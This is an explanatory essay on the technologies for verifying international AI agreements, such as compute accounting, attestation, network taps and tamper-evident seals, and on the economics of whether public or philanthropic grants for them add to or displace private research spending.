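# Additionality and crowding-out in public funding of AI verification technologies

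## What is AI verification, and who pays for it now?

AI verification means checking, without relying on trust, whether claims about how someone trained or is using an AI system are true. The verifier might be another state or an international inspectorate. The idea comes from arms control. Two rival states may both prefer an agreement to a race, but neither will hold back if it cannot tell whether the other is holding back too. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point to the late Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of politically realistic deals and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. An agreement on AI would need its own methods, most of which do not yet exist in a form that a government could use.

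Some of the technology underlying AI verification already attracts private investment, so a public or philanthropic grant may pay for something that a company would have built anyway. Economists use the word additionality for what would not have happened without a grant. Crowding-out is the fall in other parties' spending that a grant causes.

### Checking a single rule

Two states could agree that the chips in certain data centres will run finished AI models but not train new ones. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code, without changing its weights. Such a rule would let a country keep using the AI it has while it stopped building anything stronger, at least on those chips. A version of this rule is the first example claim in *AI Verification is needed for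 the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a Sheffield engineering firm that builds verification hardware.

The rule is much easier to state than to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separate the uses of chips that an operator declares from the uses it does not. For the inference rule, a verifier would have to establish that:

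- the work that the operator declares as inference really is inference;
- the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done (an operator could tell the truth about the daytime and train at night);
- no other stock of chips, in a hidden data centre or scattered over many small ones, is doing the training instead.

Compute accounting means adding up the work that chips have done. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, supplying 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained, equal to 500 chips running for the whole month. Whether that matters depends on how large a training run the agreement aims to prevent. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the result of this accounting as an argument that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They say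 this argument is not trivial to make with most methods of telling workloads apart. They also warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Clusters of about 5,000 chips could then carry out a large run together, so a verifier might have to watch fairly small data centres as well as the largest ones.

The operator has good reasons not to let anyone look. Amodo lists model weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets and unrelated details of the infrastructure among the things that should stay hidden. Weights are the obvious worry because they are ordinary files, as Longview Philanthropy points out in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, and a thief who copies them gets the benefit of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. States may also have secrets in the same buildings. Harack and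 colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will run sensitive work on these chips, and for some agreements they regard the trade-off between transparency and security as the central political problem. A workable system therefore has to show outsiders that the chips are not training while revealing as little else as possible.

### The tools

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the data behind it. An operator could use one to show that a given answer came from a given model without handing over the weights. However, producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computation than running the model. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as an option to adopt if they mature. Even if they took less computation, each proof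 would cover only one computation, so verifiers would still need to account for whatever else the chip did.

Confidential computing runs work inside a protected area of a chip whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The chip also provides attestation, a signed report of its identity and the software it is running. Nvidia already offers this feature on its AI chips. For the inference rule, the two states could approve software that serves a model and contains no training code, and the chip's report would then show that this software was running. Neither side would need to see the other's data. However, this all depends on the chip being secure. Anyone who extracts its secret signing key can forge the reports, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

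Recomputation of sampled work requires less trust in the operator's chips. The operator first commits to a record of what its cluster did. The verifier then picks pieces of the record at random, and a separate computer reruns them to see whether the results match. The record can come from network taps, devices on the cables that read the passing traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on all the information-carrying wires between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes, short fingerprints of the data that change if the data change at all. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash, and if the operator sends a more innocent version, it won't match the hash.

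Sampling reduces the number of records a verifier has to re-run. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier re-runs *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With one record in a hundred false, 300 checks give roughly a 95% chance. But this helps only if re-running a false record exposes it, which isn't guaranteed. Arithmetic on AI chips can come out slightly differently from one run to the next, so auditors have had to accept approximate matches, and a careful cheat could hide messages or extra computation within the allowed difference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) presents a way to do exact re-runs with common inference software and without identical hardware, provided that the auditor has the right information about the original run and the software avoids certain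 operations.

Researchers disagree about where the re-run should happen. Scher and Thiergart think it requires a data centre that every party trusts not to leak its secrets, which they call a tall order. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* disagrees, arguing that both sides need to trust only simple analog components that they can inspect, and that the rest of the security comes from repeating computations, cross-checking them and physically watching the equipment. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A pilot of that size can show whether the recomputation works, but not whether two hostile governments would accept the arrangement.

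Tamper-evident enclosures protect the verifier's devices while they are in someone else's building. Longview Philanthropy describes several kinds: a mesh of sensors in the casing whose electrical properties change when it is breached, circuits that respond to a breach by erasing cryptographic keys, and seals that inspectors can examine later. The casing must also release heat and allow engineers to make repairs, which limits how tightly it can be sealed. Longview has in mind cheats who fear detection, and does not expect enclosures to stop a state that is willing to break in openly.

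On-site inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and set up cameras so that chips cannot leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart say that this could begin immediately if inspectors had access, but getting access is the hard part. Inspection also supports the other tools, because seals are of little use unless someone checks them in person.

How much of this would work today depends partly on how much access one assumes. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them now, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because physical access can often make up for missing technology, though they too say the vast majority of the mechanisms they cover need years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect the hardware-based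 methods to be open to circumvention until research has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could give some assurance sooner, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

### Three things a grant could buy

A funder who wants to shorten those years has at least three places to put the money.

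In the hostile-state threat, a state that controls the site, and perhaps the chip supply, tries to deceive the verifier. An ordinary customer for confidential computing wants protection from a nosy or careless cloud provider, and is much less likely to pay for protection against an intelligence service that has the hardware to itself for months.

Grants could also fund the adaptation of commercial tools. On-chip attestation shows what software is running, but using it as evidence that no training took place requires further engineering. Companies would already have paid for much of the expensive groundwork for their own reasons.

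The money could instead build inspection capacity, meaning the trained people, instruments, test sites and rehearsed procedures that verification requires. Britain did something like this for arms control around 1990, when it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites. AI has no treaty that calls for inspections, so there is no customer to pay for this capacity.

The risk of funding work that would have happened anyway looks highest for adaptation, where companies already have buyers, and lowest for inspection. This is only a guess based on who has a reason to pay, and it could be wrong in either direction. A company may never do the last piece of engineering that a verifier needs, and a government may have been about to train inspectors anyway.

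### Who has paid so far

The identifiable money from outside industry is small and mostly philanthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, accounts for $4.1 million in 2024. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, invited proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are changes to AI hardware or the software running on it that make the hardware's use easier to verify. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million, but it published that range before choosing projects, so the amount researchers received may differ. Some government money has also reached the field. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms on racks of Nvidia H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo, which describes the site, does not give the cost or name the government.

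Demand became more visible on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That count comes from Tom Milton's August 2026 essay *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, which elsewhere puts the number above 1,300. The letter is decent evidence that people close to the technology want such tools, but weaker evidence that anyone will buy them, since the signatories were employees asking a government to act. Milton also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both expressed interest in verification, but he gives no funding figure for either.

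The British government has come closest to a public commitment since then, though still not very close. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the UK could in future draw on its heritage in semiconductor design to nurture AI verification, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Twelve days later HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The Treasury says the money is for testing, research and technical standards. Verification could fall under any of these, but the Treasury's description of the money does not mention it. Neither do the highlights of the £700 million-plus AI package in *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK.

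| Date | Funder | Sum | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $4.1 million | Philanthropic funding; total unconfirmed |
| 2025 | Longview Philanthropy | $2–10 million | Expected awards; amount paid out not established |
| 2026 | Unnamed government, for the attacking team at Lucid's test site | Not stated | Support in kind, reported by Amodo |
| October 2026 | HM Treasury, for AISI | £120 million | General funding; no stated share for verification |

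Milton also estimates that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical verification research aimed at international coordination by August 2026, and perhaps as little as £5–10 million. He counts fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers. Milton runs Amodo, which sells this kind of work, and his essay urges the British government to fund more of it. He acknowledges that the firm is "talking our own book". A low total helps his case because it makes a modest grant look transformative. On his figures, a single £10 million project would equal at least two-thirds of everything spent so far.

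At about $1.30 to the pound, the philanthropic entries for 2024 and 2025 total between £5 million and £11 million, well below Milton's ceiling. This is a weak check, because Longview's figure is an expectation and Milton may have started from the same announcements. The headcount has even less support. Milton doesn't list the projects or define a verification engineer, so it is unclear whether an academic cryptographer who spends half the week on the problem would count. With fewer than a dozen projects, an outsider with no commercial interest could settle the headcount by contacting each one.

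The estimate's scope matters more to a funder than its precision. Milton counts only research aimed at international coordination, which leaves out what companies spend on confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs for their own customers. A grant for a faster proof system could displace much more existing spending than a grant for a treaty-grade network tap, where there is little to displace.

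## What makes a grant additional, and why would a market underfund research?

Suppose a company plans to spend £5 million of its own money on faster zero-knowledge proofs, and a funder then gives it £2 million for the same work. How much the grant adds depends on what the company does with its £5 million.

| Company's own spending after the grant | Total spending | What economists call it |
|---|---|---|
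| £6 million | £8 million | Crowding-in: the grant draws out more private money |
| £5 million | £7 million | No crowding-out: the whole grant is extra |
| £4 million | £6 million | Partial crowding-out: half the grant is extra |
| £3 million | £5 million | Full crowding-out: the grant adds nothing |

Additionality is hard to establish because nobody sees what the company would have spent without the grant. The funder sees only the final total, and the company has an obvious reason to say it couldn't have managed alone.

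The table shows input additionality, which is extra spending on research. Output additionality means extra results, such as a working product or a published design, and extra spending doesn't guarantee it. If Milton is roughly right that the world has about 15 full-time verification engineers, a large grant might mostly raise their salaries or move them between projects. Behavioural additionality is a lasting change in how the recipient does research. A proof company might learn to work with arms inspectors and keep doing so after the grant ends. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* recommends that evaluators look at all three, including whether public money changes the direction of a company's research.

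Deadweight is the part of a grant that pays for something that would have happened anyway. A grant can be deadweight without crowding out private research spending. For example, a company that was already going to build a tool might accept a grant for it and move its own money to another research project. Its total research budget would not fall, so its accounts would show no crowding-out, but a funder who wanted that particular tool would have gained nothing.

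Funders can estimate what would have happened without a grant by asking the companies they turned down. Falk (2004), in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies*, used a 2003 survey of companies that had applied to Austria's industrial research fund. Of 421 that had been rejected, 22% said they carried out the project unchanged, 31% cancelled it and 47% went ahead with a revised version. Among 985 companies that had never been rejected, only 15% said they would have gone ahead unchanged without funding. This suggests that funders shouldn't put much weight on what successful applicants say they would have done without a grant.

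The smallest companies depended most on the fund. Among companies it rejected, 39% of those with fewer than ten employees cancelled their projects, compared with 13% of those with 100 to 249. These figures probably overstate the grants' effect somewhat, since the fund presumably rejected weaker projects, which companies are more likely to drop.

### Speed

Nearly half of the Austrian companies revised their project instead of cancelling it or carrying on as planned, and many of them mainly lost time. Of the 203 that described their revisions, 61% said the project took longer and 64% said the results came later. When a grant prevents such delays, Falk calls the benefit acceleration additionality.

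If a company would have finished a tool in 2032 and a grant brings it forward to 2029, the funder has bought three extra years of having the tool. Those years might be worth a great deal if two governments are ready to sign an agreement in 2030, but nothing if no government wants the tool before 2035. Some governments may also refuse to sign until they can see that checking is feasible, in which case an earlier tool could bring an earlier agreement. A funder who justifies a grant by its speed should be able to say who would use the tool in the years gained.

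### A rough formula

These considerations fit into a simple calculation:

**expected value = grant × (1 − share that would have been spent anyway) × chance the result is used × value if used**

The last term is the value of each pound of extra work if someone uses the result. The example below sets it to 1 for both recipients so that the other terms are easier to compare. All the figures are invented.

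| | Proof-software firm | Tamper-evidence laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | £10 million | £10 million |
| Share that would have been spent anyway | 80% | 10% |
| Extra work | £2 million | £9 million |
| Chance the result is used | 60% | 10% |
| Expected value, in £ million | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The firm wins, even though £8 million of its grant changes nothing. The laboratory would lose even if nobody else would have funded it, because its score would only rise to 1.0. Additionality alone is therefore a poor way to choose between grants.

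The ranking is fragile, though. The laboratory ties with the firm if its chance of use is 1.2 ÷ 9, or about 13.3%, and nobody can estimate the chance that governments will adopt a new kind of seal to within three or four percentage points. The two also tie if the firm would have spent 85% anyway instead of 80%, or if the laboratory's result would be worth a third more when used. That last possibility seems quite likely for a seal that could stop a hostile state from cheating on a treaty. With inputs this uncertain, the formula is more useful for finding which guess a decision depends on than for producing a score.

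A funder can also include speed in the calculation. Suppose the proof software will be useful for ten years, its value is spread evenly over them, and the firm working alone would have finished three years later. The £8 million then buys three of the ten years, so it is not entirely deadweight. The firm's score becomes 10 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) × 0.6, or 2.64, and the laboratory needs a chance of use of just under 30% to match it. A funder who ignores speed could badly underrate grants to companies.

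Two of the terms also tend to conflict. A company usually spends its own money because it expects customers, so the projects most likely to find a use are often the ones that would have gone ahead anyway. *Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment* (Alonso-Borrego, Forcadell and colleagues, 2012) describes how a public agency that wants a high success rate can end up picking the strongest projects from the strongest companies, which could have paid for those projects themselves or found private investors.

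### Why companies leave useful research undone

The standard case for public research funding goes back to two papers, the first of which is Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A company deciding how much research to do compares the cost with what it expects to earn. The research may also benefit people who didn't pay for it, including the company's competitors, and this benefit is called a spillover. As long as there are spillovers, some projects will cost more than the company expects to earn from them but less than they are worth to society as a whole, and the company will leave them undone.

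In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) reached a similar conclusion by treating invention as the production of information. He gave three reasons why a market would produce too little of it.

The first reason is risk. Nobody can predict the result of research from the money spent on it, and a company that can't bear the risk will avoid projects that are worthwhile on average. Insurance would normally help, but an inventor insured against failure has less reason to succeed, much as a generous fire policy makes an owner careless about fire. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. A start-up with one product can't do this.

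The second reason is that an inventor can capture only part of an invention's value. Arrow's example is the discovery that a certain metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that property should pay the discoverer, and so should a researcher who tests related metals because of the discovery. No patent system could track all these uses. Selling the information is also difficult, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

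Third, information costs almost nothing to reuse. Once it exists, the best price for society is just the cost of passing it on. But at that price nobody earns anything by producing it, and any higher price keeps some people from using it. Arrow expected these problems to be worst for basic research, whose results are mainly useful for doing more research.

Verification tools look like a particularly hard case of Arrow's second problem. A company that sells an ordinary security product can keep parts of the design secret. But if it wants two rival states to trust a seal or a network tap, it may have to let both take the device apart, and closer inspection makes the device easier to copy.

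Arrow also showed that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry. In a hypothetical market, buyers want 100 − *p* units at a price of £*p*, and a new process cuts the cost of a unit from £60 to £50. Competing producers sell 40 units at £60, so an outside inventor can charge them £10 a unit and collect £400. A monopolist would already charge £80 and make £400. With the new process it would charge £75 and make £625, a gain of £225. Society could gain £450 if the price fell to the new cost, so even the outside inventor earns less than the full benefit. A dominant chip-maker may likewise earn little extra from better attestation if customers will buy its chips anyway.

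Ugur and Trushin (2018), in *Asymmetric information and heterogeneous effects of R&D subsidies*, list several reasons why the shortfall in research might be small. Patents and commercial secrecy limit how much knowledge leaks out. Companies also need to do their own research before they can use other people's, which gives them a reason to invest even when some of the benefit goes to others. Companies racing for the same patent may together spend too much. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) took such objections seriously but still presumed that markets alone invest too little in scientific and technological knowledge.

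Even if that presumption is right, it doesn't show that a particular grant programme will do better. Arrow noted that a government has no good way of working out how much research to buy, and he cited an argument that governments are biased against risky inventions. Nelson later became dissatisfied with the whole approach. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he stood by most of his early work but wrote that we learn little about how universities and public laboratories work by showing where markets do badly. The lack of a private buyer therefore only partly justifies a grant for verification research. The funder also needs a reason to think that the laboratory receiving it can do the job.

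### Spillovers, and customers taken from rivals

A company's research can also hurt its competitors. If one company makes its proof software slightly faster than a competitor's and takes £3 million of the competitor's sales, it may earn an excellent return while society gains very little. Economists call this business-stealing, and it can lead companies to do more research than society needs. Spillovers have the opposite effect, so economists can't tell from theory alone whether companies do too little research or too much.

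Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to separate spillovers from business-stealing using data on American companies. One company's research may help others that work on similar technologies and hurt others that sell similar products, and these are often different companies. To isolate cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some companies than for others. They found that spillovers were much larger than business-stealing, and that the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid for the research. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns at the margin had risen from about 3 to about 4.

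These results strongly support public research funding in general, but they aren't enough to decide where the next £10 million should go. The funder also has to know what would have happened to each project without a grant. In the invented example below, every project costs £100,000 and creates as much benefit for others as it does for the company, so the return to society is always twice the private return.

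| Project | Return to the company | Benefit to others | Without a grant | Smallest grant that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £120,000 | £120,000 | Goes ahead | None; any grant is deadweight |
| B | £90,000 | £90,000 | Does not happen | Just over £10,000 |
| C | £20,000 | £20,000 | Does not happen | Just over £80,000 |

A funder who ranked these projects by their spillovers would choose A, which doesn't need a grant. A grant to C would be fully additional, but the project would use £100,000 of resources to produce £40,000 of benefits. Only B is worth funding, and it needs a grant of only about a tenth of its cost. But A and B look very similar from outside, and the company behind A has a strong incentive to make it sound like B.

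Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller companies generate lower social returns, because they tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use what they learn. This weakens the case for funding very small companies, which the Austrian study found were the most likely to cancel a project without a grant. A start-up building tamper-evident casings for AI chips may well have few other sources of money and do research that benefits few other companies. However, the estimates of social returns cover benefits to other companies, not the value of an agreement between states.

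### The wrong kind of research

A market can also spend heavily on a technology but direct the money to the wrong problems within it. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) questions a common view among economists that governments should support research in general and leave its direction to the market. He concedes that governments have often failed at picking winners. But if a product's price leaves out some of its benefits, research that would increase those benefits earns less than it should. For example, cloud customers pay for privacy and speed, but not for making an arms agreement more likely.

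*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) identifies two ways companies choose the wrong projects. They race towards easy projects even when harder ones would be more valuable, because a company that starts with the hard project may lose the easy one to a rival. They also favour some difficult inventions simply because they can keep a larger share of the value.

Squintani and Hopenhayn (2016), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that competition draws too much effort into high-return areas even when an inventor's profit equals the full value of the invention to society. A hypothetical race shows how this can happen. Suppose nine teams are working on a problem worth £100 million and together have a 90% chance of solving it. A tenth team would raise that to 91%, adding £1 million of expected value. But if each team is equally likely to win, the tenth team expects £9.1 million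 for itself. Working alone on a neglected problem worth £20 million, with a 30% chance of success, it would expect only £6 million. It therefore chooses the crowded problem, although it would have contributed six times as much on the neglected one.

Proof speed could be a crowded problem of this kind, while tamper evidence against a hostile state could be a neglected one. If so, a tax credit for all security research would mostly pay for more work on proof speed. Even an expensive grant programme would do little good if it funded the same work that companies were already choosing to do.

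Correcting the direction of research is harder than noticing that it's wrong. Bryan and Lemus show that an effective policy has to account for inventions that companies could have made but didn't. Common tools such as patents and prizes reward what inventors produce, and according to the version of their abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017), such policies may even leave society worse off than doing nothing. A verification funder has an advantage because it can describe some of the missing inventions. It can make a fairly specific request, such as a seal that survives six months in the hands of a hostile intelligence service, though it's much less clear whether anyone can build one at a reasonable cost.

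### Displacing other funders

A grant can displace other grants as well as company money, which matters in a field that depends on a handful of philanthropic and public funders. The charity evaluator GiveWell has worked through this problem for global health. It calls the displacement of other funders "funging" (from "fungible") and the opposite effect, in which a grant draws in money from others, "leverage".

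GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains how to account for leverage using an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. This causes the government to spend another $5,000 handing them out, and together they save 1,000 lives. Otherwise, the government would have used its $5,000 to save 250 lives. Counting both parties' spending equally gives a cost of $10 per life saved. GiveWell's preferred method counts only the charity's $5,000 but subtracts the 250 lives the government would have saved, which gives a lower cost of about $6.67. A verification funder who hopes that a pilot will draw in £20 million of public money should likewise subtract what that money would have achieved elsewhere.

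Displacement can make an otherwise identical programme much less valuable in one place than in another. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* compares two places where GiveWell could pay for medicine that protects children during the malaria season. It estimates a 20% chance that one of the two big international malaria funders would otherwise pay in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. In Sokoto, it rates the programme as about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, compared with about 11 times in Togo.

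Displacement explains only part of that gap. GiveWell assumes that money from the Global Fund, one of the two funders, would otherwise do about 14% as much good as the malaria programme. If the same is true of the other funder, a grant in Sokoto keeps 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14 of its value, or about 83%, and a grant in Togo keeps about 44%. Displacement alone would therefore lower the figure from 30 in Sokoto to about 16 in Togo, so other differences between the places must account for the rest.

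The rough formula above needs the same correction, because it treats displaced money as worthless. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI Security Institute would have paid for a network tap that a philanthropist funds instead. If the Institute then spends its money on work half as valuable, the philanthropist's grant keeps 75% of its value. If the money goes back to the Treasury for something unrelated, the grant keeps only 50% of its value for AI safety. For the same reason, displacing a company is worse than displacing a like-minded funder, at least when the company would spend the savings on something unrelated to verification.

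The probabilities in these calculations are rough. When a reader asked why GiveWell had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%, a staff member replied that such estimates are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell can check them by looking back at programmes it considered but didn't fund. Some of the bednet distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation passed over found other backers, and in 2018 GiveWell cut its estimate of that charity's cost-effectiveness by about a fifth for leverage and funging together. A verification funder could similarly track what happens to the proposals it rejects. With fewer than a dozen projects in the field, the sample would be tiny but easy to follow.

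Worrying too much about displacement can leave urgent projects unfunded. Alex Bowles of GiveWell describes two risks: filling a gap that another funder would have filled, and missing an urgent one because funders don't know each other's plans. If two funders each expect the other to pay for a test site, both may wait, and the site won't get built. In a field this small, they could ask each other, but a funder that admits it would pay anyway gives the other a good reason not to contribute.

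## Does public research money displace private money?

The Austrian survey relied on what companies said they had done after a rejection. Most research on crowding-out instead uses financial accounts to compare the research spending of companies that received public money with that of companies that didn't. This avoids relying on self-reports, but the two groups usually differed before any funding was given.

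### Finding a fair comparison

Suppose two companies each spend £3 million a year of their own money on research. Company A has just had a promising result and plans to raise its budget to £5 million, while Company B plans no change. Because of this result, a public agency gives A £1 million. A uses half the grant to replace its own money, which reduces its own spending by £500,000 to £4.5 million. That is still £1.5 million more than B spends, so comparing the two companies would make the grant appear to have drawn in private money.

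An agency that wants a high success rate will tend to pick companies like A. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, wanted governments to stop rewarding programme managers for funding projects that companies would do anyway, but conceded that such a system would be hard to run. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If a government supports declining industries, its grants will seem to cause the decline.

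Matching is meant to solve this by pairing each company that received a grant with a similar one that didn't. Marino, Lhuillery and colleagues (2016), in *Additionality or crowding-out?*, matched French companies on characteristics such as size, industry and whether they had received subsidies before. They compared both levels of spending and changes in spending. Comparing changes, a method called difference-in-differences, removes any permanent advantage that one company has over another. According to Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, the French study found strong additionality when it compared levels of spending but notable crowding-out when it compared growth.

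Even the second comparison would give the wrong result for Companies A and B, which had the same size and budget, because A's plans changed just before the grant. Matching works only if the researcher can observe whatever made the agency choose A, or something closely related to it.

When an agency ranks its applicants, researchers can estimate the effect of grants by comparing companies just above and just below the funding cut-off, a method economists call regression discontinuity. If there is enough money for four grants, the fourth company gets one and the fifth doesn't, though the agency thought them almost equally good. Comparing many such pairs comes close to an experiment. But it only measures the effect of grants on companies near the cut-off, and the best applicant may respond quite differently.

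An instrumental variable is something that changes how much public money a company or industry gets, but has no other connection to its research plans. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in national defence budgets. Roughly, they calculated:

**predicted defence research in an industry = the industry's usual share × national defence research spending**

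If aerospace usually gets 40% of the defence research budget and textiles get 1%, a £300 million increase should give aerospace £120 million more and textiles £3 million more. Wars and elections cause many of the changes in this budget, so they have little to do with whether aerospace companies had promising ideas that year. If private research then rises faster in aerospace than in textiles, the public money is a plausible cause.

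### What the reviews found

Early studies mostly ignored these problems, and David, Hall and Toole criticised nearly all of them for it in the best-known early review, published in 2000. Ugur and Trushin (2022), in *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, count 14 studies from that review, of which three found additionality, five found crowding-out and six had mixed results. Studies using American data were more likely to find crowding-out or no effect, while those using European data tended to find additionality.

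Later counts are somewhat more favourable to public funding. About 60% of the 77 studies that Alonso-Borrego and colleagues surveyed found that subsidies add to private research. But counting studies gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones and ignores the size of their effects, so a study that finds only an extra penny of private research per pound of subsidy still counts as evidence of additionality.

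In a meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, Dimos and Pugh (2016) combined estimates from 52 company-level studies published since 2000. They rejected the claim that subsidies crowd out private investment, but found no evidence of substantial additionality either. On average, companies seem to spend the subsidy on research and keep their own research spending about the same.

They also corrected for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals prefer striking results. Suppose a subsidy adds 5 cents of private spending per dollar. A small study might have a margin of error of about 40 cents either way, so its result would be statistically significant only if it exceeded 40 cents. If journals publish only significant results, readers will see the overestimates but none of the studies that found 5 cents.

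This leaves a trace that researchers can look for, because imprecise studies will tend to report larger effects than precise ones. In its simplest form, the correction fits a line through the published estimates:

**reported effect = *a* + *b* × standard error**

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. If *b* is positive, less precise studies report larger effects, which suggests publication bias. *a* is the effect a perfectly precise study would be expected to find. In their 2022 meta-analysis, Dimos and colleagues found modest bias of this kind in three of their four models of the subsidy literature, and it had grown over time. They suspect that crowding-out was once the novel finding, and that as it became familiar, researchers had more to gain from reporting the opposite.

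According to the same meta-analysis, each extra dollar of public support leads companies to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own on research. This figure combines an elasticity of about 0.015, meaning that a 10% larger subsidy raises a company's own research spending by 0.15%, with the size of the subsidy, which is typically about a fifth of what the company spends itself. For example, if a company spends $10 million of its own and receives $2 million, a 10% increase in the subsidy costs the public $200,000 and raises the company's own spending by $15,000, or 7.5 cents per extra public dollar.

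The figure is less certain than it looks. The full dataset contains 347 estimates of subsidy effects from 25 studies, but only six of those studies reported elasticities. A simpler model, which assumes that neither the effect nor the bias changed over time, gives an elasticity of 0.003, or about 1.5 cents per dollar. Dimos and colleagues have statistical reasons to prefer the larger number, but both are far closer to zero than to a dollar. For the £2 million grant to the proof company in the previous section, the two estimates imply that the company's own £5 million budget would rise by between £30,000 and £150,000.

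Studies with stricter controls for how agencies choose companies also tend to find smaller effects. In all four main models of the 2022 meta-analysis, studies that used difference-in-differences reported smaller effects. In two of the four, subsidies had less effect on high-technology companies, which is discouraging for a funder of cryptography or chip security.

None of these estimates settles whether a particular project was additional, because a grant can be deadweight without showing up as crowding-out.

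### Which companies respond

An average near zero could mean that hardly any company responds, or that some spend more and others spend less. Ugur and Trushin studied 43,650 British companies between 1998 and 2012, weighting the unsubsidized companies so that as a group they resembled the subsidized ones. Subsidies increased research at companies that were small, young or doing less research than the leaders in their industry. But over 85% of the money went to large, old and research-intensive companies, whose research investment didn't rise.

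They attribute this partly to the agency knowing less than the company. A company that is good at research has usually already found and paid for most of the projects worth doing. The agency doesn't know this, and the company's record makes it look like an excellent candidate.

The size of a grant also mattered in France. Marino and colleagues studied the years 1993 to 2009, when France offered companies both direct subsidies and a research tax credit. Companies that received both spent significantly less of their own money when the subsidy was between €145,000 and €1.8 million. Companies that received only a subsidy did so when it was between €20,000 and €55,000. A few companies with subsidies above €10 million spent more of their own money. Crowding-out also seems to have got worse after France made its tax credit more generous in 2004, perhaps because companies already had help with the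 projects they most wanted to do.

A typical grant for AI verification would probably fall in the range where the French companies cut back. Marino and colleagues found more substitution at companies with fewer than 100 workers, whereas Ugur and Trushin found that small British companies were the ones that responded. The French data left out manufacturers with fewer than 20 employees. A company's small size therefore does not by itself indicate that a grant to it is additional.

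### Early and later grants to small businesses

The American Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) provides better evidence on young companies. It began in 1982 and gives grants in two stages. Cohen et al. (2026, *Issues in Science and Technology*) put the current limits at $305,000 for Phase I and $2 million for Phase II.

The first evaluations of the US SBIR programme disagreed. According to Research Money's *Using research findings to design a better SBIR for Canada*, Josh Lerner found in 1999 that the programme helped companies increase their revenue, hire more people and attract venture capital. A year later, Wallsten found no effect on employment or on companies' investment in research. Dimos and colleagues cite his study as a case of full crowding-out.

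Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the US Department of Energy's rankings of applicants in each of its SBIR competitions to compare companies just above the cut-off with companies just below it, which is close to an experiment. In a 2014 draft, Howell reported that a $150,000 Phase I grant raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%, mostly within two years. The grants also increased patenting and revenue.

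The nine-point increase means that about one grant in eleven led to a venture investment that wouldn't otherwise have happened. At $150,000 per grant, that is roughly $1.7 million of public money for each additional company that found an investor. Whether this is a good price depends on what those companies built and what the other recipients did with their grants.

Howell thinks it unlikely that the grant merely acted as a seal of approval, steering investors towards companies that were already good. The effect was also larger for companies that had more trouble raising money, as one would expect if the grant paid for work they couldn't otherwise afford.

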